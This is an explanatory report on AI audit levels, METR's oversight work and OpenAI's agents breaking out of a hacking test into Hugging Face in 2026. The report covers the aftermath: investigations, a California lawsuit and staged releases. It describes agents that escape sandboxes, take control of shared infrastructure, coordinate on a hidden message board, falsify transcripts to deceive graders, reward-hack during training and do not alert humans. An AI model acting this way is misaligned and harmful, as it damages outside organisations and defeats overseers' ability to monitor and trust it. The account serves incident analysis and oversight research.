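| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several audit teams, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Checks of the hardware itself, independent verification by each team | Holds even if a company with ample resources tries hard to cheat |

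Suppose a company tells its auditor that it is not secretly training any powerful models. At AAL-1, the auditor records this as the company's statement. At AAL-2, the auditor can check the statement against some records of computing use, but a secret run could be missing from them. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for enough of the company's computing power to notice a large undisclosed run. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks the hardware, in case someone has falsified the records.

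Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If large investments began soon, they thought the earliest plausible dates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

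### Which level METR reached

METR's exercise fits AAL-1 best, although some of its features are closer to AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, while METR looked at internal use across four companies. The companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public, and METR obtained information about the design of their models.

At AAL-2 an auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, but METR still had to take the companies' word on important points, including how they had trained their models' reasoning and whether the models they shared were their most capable. An auditor at either of the two lower levels could miss a system that a company chose not to disclose. Anthropic probably came nearest to AAL-2, because METR had tested part of the company's monitoring from the inside.

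METR claimed that its broad analysis and deep access had let it set limits on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. It had good grounds for calling this an improvement. But the limits still depend on the companies' honesty, and METR could not make a company stay in the pilot or answer a question.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. She pointed out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor could therefore have everything AAL-3 requires and still be unsure what the evidence means. If she is right, the levels work better for questions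 such as whether a company followed its release procedure than for METR's question about rogue agents.

### What had changed by July 2026

METR's assessment window ended in mid-March, and METR published its public report nine weeks later. The companies received private reports before then, so they had longer than outsiders to act on the findings. In July, less than two months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

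The best evidence on monitoring comes from METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's system as it was on and before 21 July. They estimated that the system could monitor 75 to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

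OpenAI therefore had extensive monitoring by July and was expanding it during the review, but the monitoring still had the kind of weakness METR described in May. The estimate covers only one company at one point in time, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved after March.

Detection was still slow that summer. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, it took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice the behaviour in the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents during tests by AISI and Irregular. Not all of this counts as a failure to heed METR's report, since some of Irregular's incidents began in April, before it came out, and AISI had not taken part in the pilot. METR had also assessed agents working inside the companies, while many of these incidents happened in outsiders' test environments. Still, the incidents support METR's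 finding that agents overstep their limits when a task is hard.

After the break-in, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these investigations to trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and deployment. The companies already kept some records, since they had been able to report incidents to METR privately for the May assessment, but METR was now asking for a standing process.

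METR also recommended that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments. It tentatively planned its next round for late 2026, and ran one from August to October. The pilot's greater editorial freedom had not become standard by the summer, since METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

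## The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents overstep their limits in late May, late June and early July. The company therefore had much of the information it needed to prevent the break-in, but that information did not reach people who both understood it and could stop the tests.

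Most of what outsiders know about the sequence of events comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. OpenAI had an interest in how the story looked, so the easiest parts to believe are its accounts of several decisions that reflect badly on the company.

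### Agents that left each other messages

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It left out the safeguards it uses in its products, because a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden how well the models could hack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

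The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, from which agents could download what a task required. OpenAI did not intend agents in separate runs to communicate, but they could leave files in the store, and over several weeks they turned it into a message board. The main dates are:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Training continued |
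| 26 May | Agents used the store to reach the internet | An internal team, which saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
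| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | Responders, and their leaders in part | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | The staff running them | Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder | It did not know whose agents they were |
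| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public | OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert exposed agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's responders | They began stopping the runs after about five and a half hours, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies, once they compared notes | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and went public the next day |

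### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

The May incidents began with ordinary tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open, and another needed a protein database it could not access. The incidents could look like badly built tasks to a researcher and like unauthorised access to a security engineer. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It does not say who heard about the behaviour from the team that noticed it.

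On the same day in May, agents in unrelated research used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create content on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in and does not say whether anyone noticed it at the time. But it was a sign, more than six weeks before the break-in, that OpenAI's agents might misuse Hugging Face's services.

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was the best chance to prevent it. The responders established the essential facts, including that agents were using the store to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, since ExploitGym rewards agents for finding weaknesses. But the store was not one of the targets. Agents had gained administrator control of it the day before the alert and kept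 using that control until the store failed late on 4 July.

After the outage, staff responded much more firmly. Within two days they had removed the agents' shared credentials, blocked the known weak points and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. These steps fixed the store but did not change the models' tendency to look for a way out. The research model had also been in training during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, so it may already have learned to look for them. On 8 July its agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

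OpenAI's log also records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses soon after the rebuild. These failures were weak evidence that the repair would hold, because three attempts could easily miss a rare way out. Also, when agents share what they find, only one of them needs to succeed.

The three groups of employees each knew a different part of what had happened. The team in May had seen forbidden internet access, the responders in June had linked the message board to a hacking test, and the responders in July knew that agents had taken over the store. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand its significance when they dealt with the July compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have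 triggered an earlier response".

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the intrusion

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. Over about two and a half days they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had enough access to do much more harm, and their narrow aim probably limited it more than any barrier did.

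Hugging Face used AI to pick out related warning signs from its security records and detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had taken thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to use software built for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. In hindsight, the description fits what OpenAI's responders had seen in June and July, but OpenAI took four more days to make the connection.

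Agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off the company's own alert on 19 July. This activity had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While responders investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. In a separate run, a model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. If its agents had not attacked its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in.

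The investigation also showed how much had gone unnoticed. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This was nine days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after the observations in late May.

OpenAI then had to find every copy of the research model. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found a little-used checkpoint still running and stopped it on 29 July. A developer can withdraw a product version from its servers in a day, as OpenAI did with the flattering ChatGPT update. Experimental versions can be harder to withdraw because several research projects may be using their own copies.

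### What the models had learned in training

After the break-in, OpenAI used automated reviews of models' chains of thought to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into where OpenAI stored the original and copied the answer. Training rewarded it for this. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of its own environment to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

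These rewards reinforced the habit of looking for unintended tools when the intended ones failed. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply in one training run. A developer watching only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would have missed this change, because that rate stayed about the same.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and its creators had warned that some could be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some reason for far longer than its products allow.

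OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. Each of these was unsurprising, even if the combination may have been unusual, because training at this scale regularly produces broken tasks and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

The models also wrote openly about much of this. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of agents for programming, with less attention to research, so it found this evidence only when it went back through the records.

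### The safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI also examined whether the protections in its products would have made a difference. It tried three kinds:

- **Filters for dangerous hacking requests.** They would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
- **Automatic review.** A second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI examined.
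- **The instructions and surrounding software used in products.** In preliminary tests, these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than 100-fold, compared with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for research models.

The result for the filters is less impressive than it sounds, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. A filter that flags hacking would flag the test itself and could not distinguish the agents that had left it from those that had not. Hugging Face ran into the same limitation when its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to use a model with public weights on its own computers.

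Automatic review is more promising because it can judge individual actions. However, OpenAI has not published the rates behind the 100-fold reduction or the number of runs. It also attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, its programming tool, in another. If, for example, 20% of 10,000 runs would otherwise go out of bounds, a 100-fold reduction would leave 20 such runs instead of 2,000. That may still be too many if the agents in those runs can post what they find on a shared message board.

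OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test without filters that block hacking, but that reason doesn't apply to every safeguard. A monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't change the model's measured ability. Instructions to stay within the test might not change it either, as long as they don't discourage the model from attacking its permitted targets. OpenAI does not say whether the models solved fewer tasks under the product instructions.

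The findings also undermine the idea that internal deployment is a cautious first step. Only a small number of employees used the research model. That would limit the harm from a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it did little to limit agents that could attack outside companies. These employees had a more dangerous model than OpenAI's customers did, with fewer protections. An assessment tied to a release would also have missed this model, which is one reason METR assesses companies as a whole. A developer therefore has to match its internal safeguards to what a model can do, however few people use it.

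### The remedies and the escape of 20 September

OpenAI announced changes to its systems, its training and its response to incidents. In training, it plans to penalise misbehaviour more consistently and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. The changes most relevant to the failures in July are:

| Weakness in July | Change | Status in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes without direct internet access could reach it through shared services | Several independent barriers, and no direct or indirect access for high-risk work, except through a controlled service for specific needs | Under way |
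| OpenAI did not routinely monitor the reasoning of models in research work | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and evaluations of its leading models | In place, with the goal of covering all work in which models use tools |
| On-call staff could let a suspicious run continue | Staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Announced as the expected response |
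| Responders had no quick way to stop every run of a test | A tool that finds and halts such runs across the company | In development |
| Unusual agent behaviour fell between teams | Defined levels of severity, and named people who decide whether to stop the work | In development |

The run on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new 30-minute rule it would have stopped unless they could show that the alert was false. Axios reported that OpenAI also delayed Astra and paused some other work while it reviewed its practices.

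OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for. The company's ordinary security tool had already given it two weeks' notice, so better monitoring helps only if staff act on the alerts.

California's lawsuit alleges that on 20 September, with the new arrangements in place, an agent running on an unidentified internal model escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

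If this account is right, detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice that agents had entered another company's systems. The response had improved less. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, so the run should have stopped within about an hour. In August the company was still building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. Two hours is also a long time for agents that can gain control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

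### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI and outsiders later found more unauthorised activity. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*. The alerts covered unauthorised activity in general, so agents did not necessarily break into all of these organisations.

One incident concerned an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also lists incidents involving foreign government databases with sensitive health information among those that OpenAI or others identified after the July break-in. If these allegations concern the same event, the agents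 entered a government health system before they attacked Hugging Face, and the intrusion went unrecognised for at least two weeks, possibly much longer.

This kind of delay is hard to eliminate. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but another victim may not, and the developer would then have to find the activity in its own records. Such a search can turn up old incidents that earlier monitoring missed. As with METR's 44 incidents, a rising number of known incidents may therefore partly reflect a more careful search.

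### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a US state specifically over the agents' attacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming strict control over its experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a considerable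 number of people.

OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the argument about foreseeability. By 5 July the company had evidence that its agents could get around the controls on their test environment, so it could have foreseen another escape. It is less clear that staff should have expected an attack of this scale on another company. Whether any of this broke the law is for the court to decide.

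The state and OpenAI also differ on how the company found out. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert of 19 July started the inquiry and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies matched their evidence. Even by its own account, OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the connection.

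According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by the time of the suit. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third. A loss of control can be as minor as an agent briefly reaching the internet, and neither figure is a count of successful attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the higher figure exceeds what outside researchers had found independently.

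In September OpenAI had adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents even when unsure of their significance, so the gap needs an explanation. Some incidents may have been recent, or OpenAI may have combined several in one disclosure. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents.

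OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

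He was right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked outside systems during testing, according to Axios. But that does not answer the charge that OpenAI had specific warnings and let the work continue. The published statement also did not explain the difference between the figures of 27 and more than 80.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to make its testing safe, give up any profits from misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for the two companies would total only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently, for example one for each misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order governing how it tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

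## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, the day OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, published an outside account of how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the investigation's terms, methods and findings. This work was separate from METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

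### The terms

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, so they worked there for six days in all. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
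- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could therefore say that the test had contributed to the break-in, but not how much OpenAI's training had contributed. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

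OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, from the first time a model gained administrator control of the internal package store to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

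METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could outline the scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

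The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could request data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

### AI models as analysts

The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent had thought and done. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average was two million, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 54 working years to finish them.

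The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI switched off Sol's filters for hacking content, which had hindered the analysis. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could but had to trust much of the rest.

One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler problem was that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the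 board had approved the submission.

The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer might have had different blind spots, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run a model with public weights on its own computers.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. By the rule for rare faults in section one, up to about 3% could still be missing even if they had matched all 100 messages.

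### Transcripts that agents had altered

Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They expected an automated grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. On 9 July they learned to add false text to the recorded output of a command. Two days later they could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

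The investigators had Sol search every transcript for such changes. It found clear evidence of them in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and all were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Sol missed at least one case the investigators knew about. They also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They reasoned that agents able to hide large changes would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and that setting up the false commands left visible traces in the transcripts.

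The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the store and could have changed old messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They thought significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

### What the agents wanted

The investigation provided figures that OpenAI had not published on the scale of the agents' collaboration. An agent stuck on an impossible task posted the first message on the main board late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

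The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it broke into the target program. Within an hour of the first message, an agent had suggested how to calculate the flags from public information, and another later confirmed that the method worked.

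But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. On an impossible task, there was no legitimate way to obtain it. They therefore looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked, so that they could deceive it.

Sol's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour supports this. It classed 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

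OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were guarding against, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. The difference in motive matters for prevention because better protection for answer keys would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the grader.

Besides swapping tips, the agents also coordinated their work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. Some left scripts that would report on the grader after the agents themselves had shut down. A lone agent could not have done this, because it would no longer have been running when the results came in.

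Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset from a hacked system because it considered this manipulation of a real person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. At least in this incident, OpenAI could not have relied on any of its agents to report what was happening.

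### What they could not determine

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All 11 agents that Sol had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The attack had therefore weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended the runs, but did not know what it was. They also could not tell whether the agents would otherwise have deceived the grader.

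One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the research model.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive depends on what the agents wrote, which may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic relied on the same kind of evidence in July, when it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript, with the evidence edited to make a simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged the possibility of real harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote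 that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. Wijk and colleagues could not run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's research model.

### How independent the investigation was

There are good reasons to object to the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that read them and decided which non-public details the public could see. METR also relies on AI companies for free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

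The investigators also admitted that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. OpenAI's feedback led them to change the report's emphasis and tone in places, but they stand by their conclusions.

The argument for accepting such terms is that the public would otherwise have had only OpenAI's account, and that access improved when the investigators pointed out gaps. For the first visit, OpenAI selected transcripts that showed signs of the intrusion. The investigators could use these to study the attack, but not to determine what share of agents on the board had joined it. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back, and for the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board.

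With the extra access, the investigators corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought a term used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They could also now trace almost any message to its author.

The investigation produced good evidence about what the agents did, including facts that embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not check how the company behaved. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or verify its claims, and they did not examine why staff had let the tests continue after earlier warnings.

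Other outside reviews have had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic did not veto it and made no redactions.

### Routine investigations and the model of aviation

The routine investigations that METR called for after the break-in have a precedent in aviation, where governments require them after accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, can compel companies to provide evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, but the board determines the cause. Under international rules, the purpose of these investigations is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

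| | Aircraft accidents | METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A government, under international rules | The company | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood |
| Who leads it | A public investigator | Independent researchers, or the company with a thorough outside review | Outsiders on the agents' behaviour, OpenAI on the rest |
| Evidence | Wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance records, interviews | All models involved, full transcripts, training data, interviews | Transcripts, messages and interviews, but not the main model or its training data |
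| Causes examined | Technical, human and organisational | The agents' motives, their origins in training and deployment, and whether remedies address them | The agents' reasoning and the design of the test |
| Time | Often a year or more | Weeks or months, with narrower findings sooner | Four weeks from agreement to publication |

The investigations METR proposes are meant to find causes, as aviation accident investigations are, but they depend on companies agreeing to take part. A company can refuse access to a model or leave its own decisions out of scope, whereas an airline cannot end an accident investigation by withholding its flight recorders.

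AI investigators could have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can rerun the same model under slightly different conditions. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their training data to see which parts produced the behaviour. Both methods require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators use it. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock its research model away, but letting investigators use it in a controlled environment would have preserved the most useful evidence.

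### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents in which Claude had entered real companies' systems during tests. The terms appear broader than OpenAI's. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed.

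While preparing transcripts for METR's inquiry in August, Anthropic's staff found a set that their July search had missed. It recorded a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which had gone unrecognised for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

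That search also depended on AI readers. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Sol had been similarly uncritical of the agents it analysed for Wijk and colleagues. METR will need to guard against this if it uses AI to read Anthropic's transcripts.

The eight weeks after the announcement ended on 4 November. METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's AI research the next day, but it was separate from the inquiry into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by the start of December.

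## Staged access and a shelved release: Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Outside investigators usually start work after damage has been done, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also tried to prevent damage by changing how they released their most capable models. Iterative deployment works best when early harm is small and the developer can undo a release. Neither is likely with a model that can break into well-protected computers, because one user, or the model itself, could do lasting damage within hours. The two companies therefore gave some models only to selected users, reserved certain abilities for testers, and in one case cancelled a release.

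Developers can learn from selected users whether a model is useful and whether its safeguards obstruct legitimate work, but they learn much less about misuse. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary users would attempt a serious attack, a random group of 500 would include such a person only about 5% of the time, and a vetted group would include one even less often. A trial without serious misuse is therefore weak evidence that a general release would be safe.

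Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This kept the model away from most potential attackers but did not bind Anthropic's competitors. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and did not give any model before Astra its highest hacking-risk rating.

A developer can also stop offering a model after launch. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended soon after its release. Suspending a model prevents further use but does not reverse what people have already done with it. A later version, Fable 5.2, roughly matched OpenAI's best model on a general index of capabilities, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

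### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. If a model reaches the High level in an area such as hacking or biology, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

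A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

These definitions leave much to judgement. If a model can break into 8 of 40 hardened systems, someone has to decide whether 8 is "many", and later whether the safeguards have reduced the risk "sufficiently". At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders can supply evidence but have no vote under the framework.

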